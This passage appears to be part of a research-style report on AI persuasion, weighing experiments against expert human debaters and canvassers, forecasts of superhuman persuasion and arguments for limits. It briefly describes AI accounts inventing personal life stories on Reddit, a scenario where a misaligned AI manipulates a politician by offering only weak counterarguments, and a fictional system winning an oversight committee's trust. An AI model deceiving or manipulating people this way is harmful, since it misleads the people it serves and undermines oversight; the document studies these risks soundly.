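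A fair comparison would randomly assign people from the same population to old and new models during the same weeks. It would cover many issues and keep conversation length and the rating scale the same. It would test each model with both a common prompt and the prompt that works best for that model, since a common prompt alone can make a persuasive model look weak. It would also match models by size and price, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was a faster and cheaper kind of model than Gemini 3. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says Google DeepMind has published its test materials, which would let others run the same tests on later models.

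Such a study would have to be large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and each model talks to *n* people, the standard error of the difference between two models is

standard error = √(2 × 25² ÷ *n*)

With 5,000 people per model, and without adjusting for their earlier ratings, the uncertainty is half a point. That is small enough to detect a gain of 1.6 points from ten times the computing power, but too large to detect a gain of half a point from doubling it.

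None of these experiments measured whether people were becoming more wary of chatbots or more trusting. Repeating the test every year with one unchanged model would show this. If the old model's effect fell from 10 points to 7 while each new model still scored 10, a chart of new models would look flat because their greater capability had offset people's growing wariness. An open model would be best for this, since researchers can keep a copy after its developer stops offering it.

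Until someone runs such tests, the evidence supports a weaker claim than premise 3. Some new versions are clearly more persuasive than those they replaced, and post-training can produce a large gain within months. Nobody has shown that every generation brings such a gain. Post-training could also make a model less persuasive, for example if a developer trained it to present both sides.

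## AI against expert human persuaders

Premise 4 includes the forecast that AI will surpass human persuaders. Whether it already has depends on which people it is compared with and on the kind of persuasion. Hackenburg (2026) described his subject as "the science of superhuman persuasion" in a talk in Cambridge that March, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* He and his colleagues later gave their paper on the experiments a more modest title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

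### What "superhuman" could mean

Someone who calls AI a superhuman persuader may mean that it persuades better than:

- a typical person;
- a typical professional, such as a salesperson or a canvasser;
- the best humans in one channel, such as text chat;
- the best humans in every channel, including speeches, friendships and face-to-face negotiation.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, uses similar tiers: median human, median professional, peak human and genuinely superhuman. Its examples of peak humans include Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation and Henry Kissinger in diplomacy. A genuinely superhuman persuader would have to be meaningfully better than such people in several important respects, so beating champions in text chat wouldn't be enough.

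Linch's best guess is that current AI is between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. This is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies as well as making arguments. Linch also gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world than to results from contrived experiments. Linch's estimate could therefore be right even if AI were more persuasive than every human in text chat.

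### An earlier result against paid laypeople

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI persuaders with humans who earned a bonus for succeeding. People took a ten-question quiz for money while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. They chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. When that answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall.

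Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question. People seem to have trusted Claude less after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. Among those who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, agreement with Claude later fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. The quiz had answers that people could be sure of, so an unreliable partner was easier to spot than it would be in an argument about immigration.

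### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for much stronger human opponents. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age, and typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to argue from facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

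| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople from the survey site Prolific | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | £24 an hour, plus about £8 a conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
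| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Every group except the random laypeople also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The bonuses per conversation rose with a persuader's effect relative to AI's, so the tournament winners and debaters had a direct incentive to match it. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policy positions, picking those they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

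Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. AI was also ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position and smaller among those who already knew a lot about the issue.

A few people could still be better than AI even if their group's average is lower. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each layperson and debater separately, and none was higher than AI's. The highest was a debater's, at 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. Each person held too few conversations for a precise estimate, and the method pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. Without this adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16. The experiments can't rule out a human who is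 better than AI at this task, but such people must be rare even among champions.

### Coaching the humans and slowing down the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions to see whether they could catch up with the AI, and 43 came. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

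The debaters picked up some of the AI's habits from the coaching. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a 54% increase. But their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance, and AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them. The coaching took only one day's work in total, so a year of practice might achieve more.

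In the other test, Hackenburg and colleagues handicapped one group of AI persuaders by making them write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before replying. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words per message and replied in under a second.

The waiting was easy to program, but the models often ignored instructions about length. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

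today's target = (debaters' average − share of conversations completed × model's average so far) ÷ share of conversations remaining

Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its target for the remaining 60% is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average to 51.

With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). AI without the limits was 4.2 points more persuasive than AI with them. Since the researchers assigned the limits at random, this is good evidence that length and speed together caused most or all of AI's lead. It is weaker evidence about which of the two mattered, because both changed at once.

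### What the claim counts explain

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI wins because it can fit more information into a conversation. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Listeners rated the limited AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. They rated it only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them, and they found it more human.

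Across the groups of human persuaders and the AI models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. That figure compares a small number of group averages, so it doesn't show how well the number of claims explains why one listener changed their mind and another didn't, which depends on much else. The relationship is logarithmic, so an increase from 10 claims to 20 goes with the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40.

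As in the 2025 experiments, the researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself. A longer message also has room for a fuller answer to the listener's objection and more signs of expertise, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate several such explanations. The coaching results give another reason to doubt that the number of claims explains persuasiveness. The reported increase implies that debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and fewer than five afterwards, while the limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something other than the number of claims helped them.

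The quiz experiment also gives little support to the idea that Claude was more persuasive simply because it wrote more. Claude's messages averaged 70 words and the humans' 14, but when Liu and colleagues considered several features of the writing together, the amount of text no longer clearly explained Claude's advantage. Words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", explained part of it. A long list of evidence may be less useful for a quiz question with two possible answers than in a policy debate.

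Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who argues more optimistically that if facts are what persuade people, that is good news about human reasonableness. But participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had little ability to tell which claims were true. The correlation between how accurate they thought the claims were and how accurate the claims actually were was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, accounting for 75% of the variation instead of 89%, though with so few groups to compare, that difference may be due to chance. Responding to evidence without being able to check it is reasonable only if the speaker is usually right,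 and some of the AI models were much less accurate than the human persuaders.

### Donations, and what was left months later

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations instead. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The canvassers had an advantage too, because their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

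AI again raised more than the canvassers, by 10.8 percentage points of the bonus, or about 11 pence a person. Compared with a control group, Claude raised donations by 17.2 points and the canvassers by 6.4. More people gave, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

Linch objects that fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. By comparison, the firm's team raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 each. Participants in the experiment were also giving away money they had just received. The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends beyond opinions to small gifts of real money, but it doesn't show whether the same conversation would persuade someone to set up a monthly payment.

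In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back for a follow-up survey, four to ten months after the conversation for most of them. AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

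Months later, the AI's remaining effect was not much larger than the 1.2 points by which campaign advertisements moved opinions of candidates soon after people saw them. Its remaining lead over human persuaders can't be much more than two points, unless the humans ended up moving people away from the position they argued for. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't.

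A fading effect matters less if the persuader can come back. A canvasser may visit a house once before an election, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or strengthen it. The quiz suggests that repetition can also make AI less persuasive, at least when people notice its mistakes.

### Typed messages between strangers

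All the conversations were in writing, which may have suited debaters and AI better than canvassers, whose work depends on a friendly manner at the door. The canvassers were no more persuasive than the tournament winners, who were members of the public with a talent for the task. A canvasser who has had ten thousand conversations may have learned a great deal about faces and tone of voice that is useless in a text chat. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled listening over video added nothing. Neither finding settles what would happen in a courtroom or a negotiation.

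The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Much real persuasion happens between people who know each other, as when a doctor writes to a patient or someone asks a friend to vote. A person they trust may persuade them with only one reason, or none. The experiments didn't include politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, some of whom rely heavily on their reputations.

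Participants had signed up for paid surveys and expected to spend time on them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls this "easy-mode persuasion". He accepts that frontier models are superhuman on paper, but thinks that people willing to take part probably don't hold their views very strongly. Human persuaders had the same easy audience, so this objection casts more doubt on the size of AI's effect than on its lead over humans. That lead might not hold if reluctant audiences reacted differently to long messages. Someone paid to read 294 words may read them all, but someone interrupted during dinner may stop after the first line, in which case a short message from a person could do better.

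Some evidence comes from people who were not paid to take part. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich let AI accounts argue on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. They also made up life stories, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so deception may account for some of that result. The result may also not apply to less receptive audiences, since people who post there have already agreed to listen.

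Two rules of the chat platform probably put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They couldn't copy and paste, a rule meant to keep out AI-written text, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who texts with voters can write good paragraphs in advance and paste them in. Since length and speed account for AI's lead over the debaters, a debater with prepared answers might close part of the gap, though nobody has tested how much.

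These experiments support something close to the third claim on the list, that AI persuades better than the best humans in one channel. In typed conversations between strangers, with listeners who had agreed to pay attention, AI was more persuasive than the best-prepared people tested so far. The experiments don't support the claim that AI persuades better in every channel.

### Does greater volume count as greater skill?

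Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the limits on the AI's length and speed "artificial constraints". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a point. No one who uses AI to persuade will make it wait 92 seconds before answering, so its speed is part of what listeners will face. The volume of claims also takes more than fast typing, because a system that produces 37 claims bearing on what a listener has just said has to draw on a lot of knowledge and select what is relevant.

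On the other hand, by a skilled persuader people usually mean someone who finds the right argument and puts it well. By that standard, the limited AI was about as good as a coached champion, which is remarkable for a machine but not superhuman. Without limits, AI wrote more than five times as many words per message as the debaters did and had about one and a half times their effect.

For premise 4, effect per conversation is the better measure, because that is the effect people's defences have to withstand. Effect per word is more useful for understanding where the advantage comes from, and so which defences might work. If AI won by finding a perfect phrase for each listener, a listener could do little about it, but an advantage that comes from length would be easier to reduce. For instance, a platform could cap the length of messages from automated accounts. The experiment suggests that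 such a cap would also work on a better model, provided the model didn't learn to persuade more with each word.

### Whether the throughput advantage can keep growing

Techdirt infers that AI will become still more persuasive, because its lead over humans comes from knowledge and speed, and both are improving. But more speed probably won't make AI more persuasive within one conversation. AI already replies in under a second, and a listener would hardly notice if the next generation took half as long.

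Reading speed also limits how much an AI can write in a conversation. Six messages of 294 words total about 1,760 words, which take seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. That is half of a typical 14-minute conversation. If the next model wrote twice as much, reading would take all 14 minutes and leave no time to reply. The limit is even lower in speech, because a voice that talks much faster than a person is hard to follow, so AI might have little or no throughput advantage on the telephone.

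More claims would also bring smaller gains. Suppose, generously, that the number of claims caused the whole difference of 4.2 points between AI with the limits and AI without them. On a logarithmic scale,

gain = 4.2 × ln(new number of claims ÷ old number) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12)

Going from 12 claims to 37 adds 4.2 points, or about 0.17 for each extra claim. Doubling the number from 37 to 74 would add 2.6 points, or about 0.07 for each extra claim, and few people would want to read that many claims about one issue.

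So later generations probably can't extend their lead much by writing more or faster to one person. They could still improve by choosing better claims, which would show up as a greater effect at the same length. Repeating the test with the limits on, using each new model against the same human standard, would detect this. If the limited AI began to beat coached debaters at 51 words a message, its advantage would no longer depend on volume. The number of people AI could reach can also keep growing, since one system can hold a million conversations at once and a debater can hold one, but this doesn't change its effect on each person.

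## Forecasts of superhuman persuasion and arguments for an upper limit

The first half of premise 4 is that AI will surpass human persuaders. Forecasters have been writing about this since at least 2020, so there is now a short track record to assess. AI would also have to keep improving to stay ahead of people's adaptation, but there are several arguments that persuasion has an upper limit. If that limit were close to what AI can already do, people's defences could catch up.

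### Forecasts from 2020 to 2025

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses tools such as news feeds, chatbots, software for testing advertisements, and programs that coach a human persuader. Kokotajlo thought these tools would probably improve gradually and slowly, and that defences would improve too, so people's collective ability to work out what is true would decline, but not massively. He thought the balance might shift towards persuaders before AI matched people at most other things, partly because the tools could learn constantly from a whole population, while earlier propagandists had to wait a long time for unclear results.

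In 2021 Barnes gave more exact forecasts in *Risks from AI persuasion*, with a definition for each kind of persuasion:

- Highly competent persuasion: someone talks to a charismatic AI avatar for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie and show them fake videos. About half the time, they come away trusting it more than other sources, and still do for the next few days.
- Moderately competent persuasion by a companion: after some months, about half of users have an emotional bond with an AI persona. It affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls it can choose the opinions.
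- Moderately competent persuasion by an assistant: an AI is so reliable on everyday matters that about half of users also turn to it when they can't check the answer. They let it filter much of the information they receive.

Barnes gave the first a 15% chance, and each of the others a 30% chance, of being technically possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up".

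On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which gave no date for either development and did not define "superhuman". In a 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an AI deliberately taking over.

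In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, AI becomes superhuman at politics in November 2027. A fictional system called Agent-5 becomes far better at office politics than any group of humans. It has access to the company's emails and internal messages, and it can identify what evidence would make the oversight committee trust it more. Within a few months it is a trusted adviser to most senior government officials. It influences them by adjusting its advice and arranging favours between them, which is a very different task from winning a debate with a stranger.

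### How the forecasts look in December 2026

| Forecast | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2020 | Slow, gradual progress | Too cautious about persuasion in conversation |
| *Risks from AI persuasion*, 2021: highly competent | Warned listeners trust AI above other sources for days | Untested |
| *Risks from AI persuasion*, 2021: companion or assistant | Influence like a partner's, or more trust than friends get | Untested |
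| Altman, 2023, narrow reading | AI beats the best humans in one channel first | Correct for text chat |
| Altman, 2023, broad reading | AI beats the best humans in every channel first | Not yet |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI beats any group of humans at politics inside institutions | Not due until November 2027 |

Altman's forecast has held up best, if "superhuman" means better than the best humans in one channel. AI out-persuaded champion debaters in typed conversations while it was still worse than people at much other work. If the word covers persuasion as a whole, the forecast has not yet come true, since Linch puts AI below the median professional. Whether superhuman persuasion came "well before" superhuman general intelligence can't be judged until AI is superhuman in general. If that happened in 2027, the gap would be a year or two.

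Kokotajlo expected slow progress, but AI went from being on average only as persuasive as ordinary people, in studies published up to 2025, to being more persuasive than world champions a year later. His forecast was mainly about society, though, and these experiments don't measure how well a society reasons.

The 2026 experiments can't settle those forecasts, because they measured opinions on a single issue after one conversation, whereas Barnes's definitions are about which source people trust. The experiments do weaken one of Barnes's reasons for doubt, that short interactions seemed unable to change political views. Canvassing had small effects, and only about 5% of Americans had switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. Conversations of about ten minutes have since moved opinions on policies considerably, but party loyalty is much firmer than an opinion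 on a policy such as the state pension age.

*AI 2027*'s persuasion forecasts can't be checked yet, but its general pace can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario was published 31 months before November 2027. At the slower pace, the stage it predicts for that month would take 34 to 44 months to reach and arrive in 2028.

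Todd found that most forecasters of the past 18 months had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their forecasts were fairly accurate if "in six months" was read as "in six to 18 months". In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open math problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one such problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

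That record is only a modest reason to distrust predictions that AI persuasion is about to stall. Tadepalli points out that nobody knows how well progress on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, carries over to fuzzy ones like persuasion. Most forecasters also underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, but Todd notes that they rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

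Todd could score his own predictions because many came from LEAP, a forecasting panel whose questions had definite answers, such as a score on a mathematics test. Questions about persuasion need the same precision. "Will AI achieve superhuman persuasion by 2028?" can't be answered as written because it doesn't specify the human opponents, the channel or the time between the conversation and the final measurement.

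### Did evolution make people hard to persuade?

Barnes argues that natural selection should have left few easy ways to manipulate people, because anyone who trusted every stranger would have been easy to rob. Barnes adds that deliberate attempts to find such ways have mostly failed. One was MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research programme on mind control, although Barnes suspects it was badly run.

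Dan Sperber and colleagues set out the theory behind this in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). Speakers can gain by misleading listeners. If people lost by listening, on average, they would stop, and communication would collapse. People still listen to one another, so they must have ways of filtering what they hear. One is to judge whether the speaker is competent and means well. Another is to check the content against what they already believe. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues that propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they go against people's existing views.

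The argument is strongest where a mistake harms the person who makes it. Someone who hands their savings to a stranger suffers for it, but someone with a mistaken opinion about the monarchy usually doesn't. Barnes similarly distinguishes beliefs that guide people's actions from beliefs they profess to show which group they belong to. The second kind is probably easier to change and matters less. Evolution may therefore have left people well defended against fraud but poorly defended against persuasion on the questions used in experiments.

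Mercier also argues that exhausted or overloaded people tend to reject what they hear. The 2026 experiments seem to conflict with this, because AI persuaded more when it made more claims. But participants could read at their own pace, so they may not have felt overloaded.

A more serious reply is that these filters protect people from strangers, but people get to know an AI assistant over time. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which an AI tries to make a politician distrust a loyal adviser. The politician has good reason to believe the AI, because its earlier advice was good and ignoring it on an infrastructure bill cost the state $40 million. A think tank's report supports the AI's claim and the chief of staff agrees with it, but both the think tank and the chief of staff relied on the same AI. When the politician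 asks for counterarguments, the AI presents the weakest ones it can find.

In this story the politician is vigilant in the way Sperber describes, but still accepts a false claim because it is plausible and its source has a good record. *Powerful misaligned AIs* argues that a useful adviser can get people to accept a false claim that is only slightly outlandish, not that an AI could make them believe anything, such as that 1 + 1 = 3. This is still a change of belief brought about by communication, though someone might call it deference rather than persuasion.

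The story assumes that the politician rarely catches the AI in an error. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people seem to have trusted Claude less after they caught it arguing for a wrong answer. A second AI might expose the first one's lies, though the politician would then have to decide which to believe. The evolutionary argument is a good reason to think that strangers, human or artificial, will struggle to make people act against their own interests, but it gives little reason to think the same of an adviser whom people have found reliable for a year.

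### How far honest evidence can go

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow proved that some kinds of persuasion have an exact limit. Their example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

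Suppose 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty. The judge would convict nobody without an investigation, and only the 30 guilty defendants with a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, so a judge who reasons perfectly convicts all 60, including the 30 who are innocent.

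A cleverer prosecutor couldn't get a 61st conviction. At least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty, and there are only 30 guilty people. In general, when the starting probability is below the threshold,

highest possible share of convictions = starting probability ÷ threshold = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

Intelligence doesn't appear in this formula. If the judge thought only 1% of defendants were guilty, the best possible prosecutor would get convictions in 2% of cases. This may be part of why it is so hard to persuade people of absurd claims.

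Real listeners differ from the judge in ways that can raise the limit. They seldom know how a persuader selected the evidence. Suppose the judge thinks that the investigation incriminates only 10% of innocent people, when in fact it incriminates everyone. Each result then seems to imply a probability of guilt of

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81

and the judge convicts all 100 defendants. Real persuaders can also lie, and in the 2026 experiments listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. They can change the threshold too. A prosecutor who persuaded the judge that a 40% chance of guilt was enough could get 75 convictions.

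Other differences lower the limit. Real listeners may stop paying attention, keep their first opinion whatever the evidence, or hear from the other side. A defence lawyer who could order her own investigations would try to clear every innocent defendant, and if she succeeded, the prosecutor would be back to 30 convictions.

Experiments suggest that people don't make enough allowance for one-sided evidence. A listener who reasoned like the judge would sometimes move towards the persuader's side and sometimes away from it, and over many cases these movements would cancel out. In the prosecutor's best case, the average probability of guilt after the investigation is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, which is still 0.3. But in the 2025 experiments, which covered 707 issues, AI moved average opinion towards the side it argued for. The comparison is loose because an attitude isn't a probability, but it is a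 reason to doubt that Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit holds for the people chatbots talk to.

### Diminishing returns

In their 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. At that rate, raising the 10.6 points achieved by the most advanced models of the time to 20 through scale alone would take about 800,000 times as much computing power.

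Each additional point therefore takes more computing power than the last, but the formula sets no upper limit, because a logarithm never stops rising. If the computing power used in training grew fourfold each year, the formula would predict a steady gain of almost one point a year for as long as that growth continued. Developers can also use post-training and prompts to make models more persuasive, though these methods may also have diminishing returns, since reply selection helped the companies' own models much less than weaker open ones.

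The rating scale also limits how much persuasion can be measured. If listeners start at an average of 50, nobody can move them by more than 50 points, and the 13.9 points that AI achieved against the debaters is a little over a quarter of that. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who at first opposed the position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. Some of the rest may be impossible to persuade, but the experiment can't show how many.

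How much more persuasive AI can become also depends on why making more claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little, a long list may look like a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to the listener. If the third explanation is right, a model that could identify that argument in advance would need only one claim, and limited reading time would hardly matter. The small benefit from personalisation so far is evidence against the third explanation, but the models had only a few facts about each person.

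A plateau in test results could also come from the tests. Linch notes that OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's r/ChangeMyView-style arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the model reached the 98th in the covert Zurich experiment on the forum itself. The two studies measured success differently, and the Zurich accounts lied about who they were, so the comparison doesn't show how much the first study understated the model's ability. It does suggest that stricter test rules can make the same model look less capable.

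### Noisy feedback

AI improves fastest on tasks where developers can easily check its answers. Barnes points out that persuasion provides poor feedback. A rating taken right after a conversation is easy to collect, but people may not believe what they say in it, and any change in their views may soon fade.

Barnes also replies that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. If people's changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 20 points and a developer wants to detect a one-point difference between two ways of arguing, the standard error should be about half a point, which takes 3,200 people in each group. Thirty million conversations would allow about 4,700 such comparisons, far more than any advertising agency of Hopkins's time could have run.

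Lasting persuasion is much harder to optimise. In the 2026 experiments, about 15% of AI's effect remained months later. If the one-point difference shrank in the same proportion, to 0.15 points, a developer would need 44 times as many people to detect it. The same budget would then allow only about 105 comparisons, even if everyone answered the follow-up survey. A system trained on immediate reactions could therefore become very good at changing ratings briefly without getting much better at producing changes that last.

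This obstacle may shrink as people talk to the same assistant every day. A company that records those conversations could see whether someone's opinions changed over several months without paying for a survey. The company might not even be trying to persuade anyone. Barnes warns that training on customers' approval tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and strengthen their existing beliefs, which would be one form of the accidental persuasion that worries Altman.

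### Having something to offer

People often persuade each other by offering something in return. *levels of superpersuasion* uses this as a reason to doubt that AI could match even an ordinary human at persuasion in general. An employer can offer money and status, and a car salesman can at least offer a ride in a nice car, but an AI that can only talk can offer none of these.

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, replies that a persuader can offer other people's goods. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who had almost no formal power as the Democratic leader in the US Senate. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable, found out which senators wanted which seats, and arranged exchanges that left them better off. He gained influence because everyone knew they had him to thank, even though many senators disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted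 could find far more such trades and persuade people by truthfully telling them that a deal was good for them.

Binder concludes that rational persuasion alone sets a lower bound on an AI's persuasive ability, and that for a sufficiently intelligent AI this bound would be well above human level. The argument is sound if the AI has the necessary access. Johnson could deliver the seats because he was the leader, but a chatbot that nobody has authorised to arrange anything can't. Binder also accepts that competition between AIs might reduce each one's share of the gains. He describes influence growing through knowledge and connections, which could continue even if the effect of a single conversation had stopped growing.

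Bribes and threats can also get people to comply, and *my brush with superhuman persuasion* includes the argument that they are the most effective forms of persuasion and that AI will therefore become vastly superhuman at persuasion. But threats are coercion, and forecasts of this kind should count coercion separately because someone can give in to blackmail without changing their mind about anything.

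### Where a limit might be

In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including him. Tadepalli quotes the post next to Altman's. Musk's wording suggests that a system could overwhelm someone in a single encounter, a much stronger claim than any experiment supports.

*levels of superpersuasion* gives good reasons to doubt the extreme version, in which an AI could make anyone do anything by talking to them. Intelligence can't always make up for missing information or limited options. A superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces, and an AI in a text chat sees little of a person's mind and can act on it only through words. Human behaviour may also be like the weather, too chaotic for anyone to steer precisely for long. Even the most famous persuaders owed much to their circumstances.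 Rasputin, for example, influenced the Russian royal family partly because they believed he could heal their son.

Yet the highest level of persuasion that the post presents as plausible is far above what AI has achieved. At that level, an AI would be as persuasive as the most charismatic leaders in history and could address many people at once, adapting its case to each of them. According to the post, this tailoring would probably add little beyond about a hundred types of listener.

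None of the arguments for an upper limit on AI persuasion shows that the limit is near present performance. The case for a nearby limit is strongest for a single typed conversation between strangers, where reading time already restricts how much additional claims can help, but even there a model might improve by choosing its claims better. There is too little evidence to estimate a limit for an assistant that someone has relied on for months. Researchers could give people such an assistant for six months, have it argue for a position on a harmless question, and compare its effect with that of an unfamiliar chatbot making the same case.

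## Persuasive skill and actual influence outside experiments

The limits on reading time and on the rating scale apply once someone is already talking to an AI. Outside experiments, a persuader also has to get people to talk, and the overall result depends on five things:

- reach, or the share of voters the persuader contacts;
- engagement, or the share of those voters who respond;
- effect per conversation, or how far each of them moves at first;
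- persistence, or the fraction of that shift that remains when it matters, for example on election day;
- opposition, or what the other side achieves with the same voters.

As a rough approximation,

average shift across all voters = reach × engagement × effect per conversation × persistence − the other side's average shift

Reach, engagement, effect and persistence multiply, so influence stays small if any one of them is tiny. Experiments on successive models have mainly shown a rise in effect per conversation. The researchers supply reach and engagement by recruiting and paying participants. Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other's gains. If two parties text the same voters and both switch to the same better model, the net shift may not change.

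### Chatbots arguing for real candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues brought the experiments closer to real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) by running theirs during the 2024 American presidential race and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two main candidates, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

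*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments in several countries. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to stay polite and factual. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than existing supporters. Across the countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

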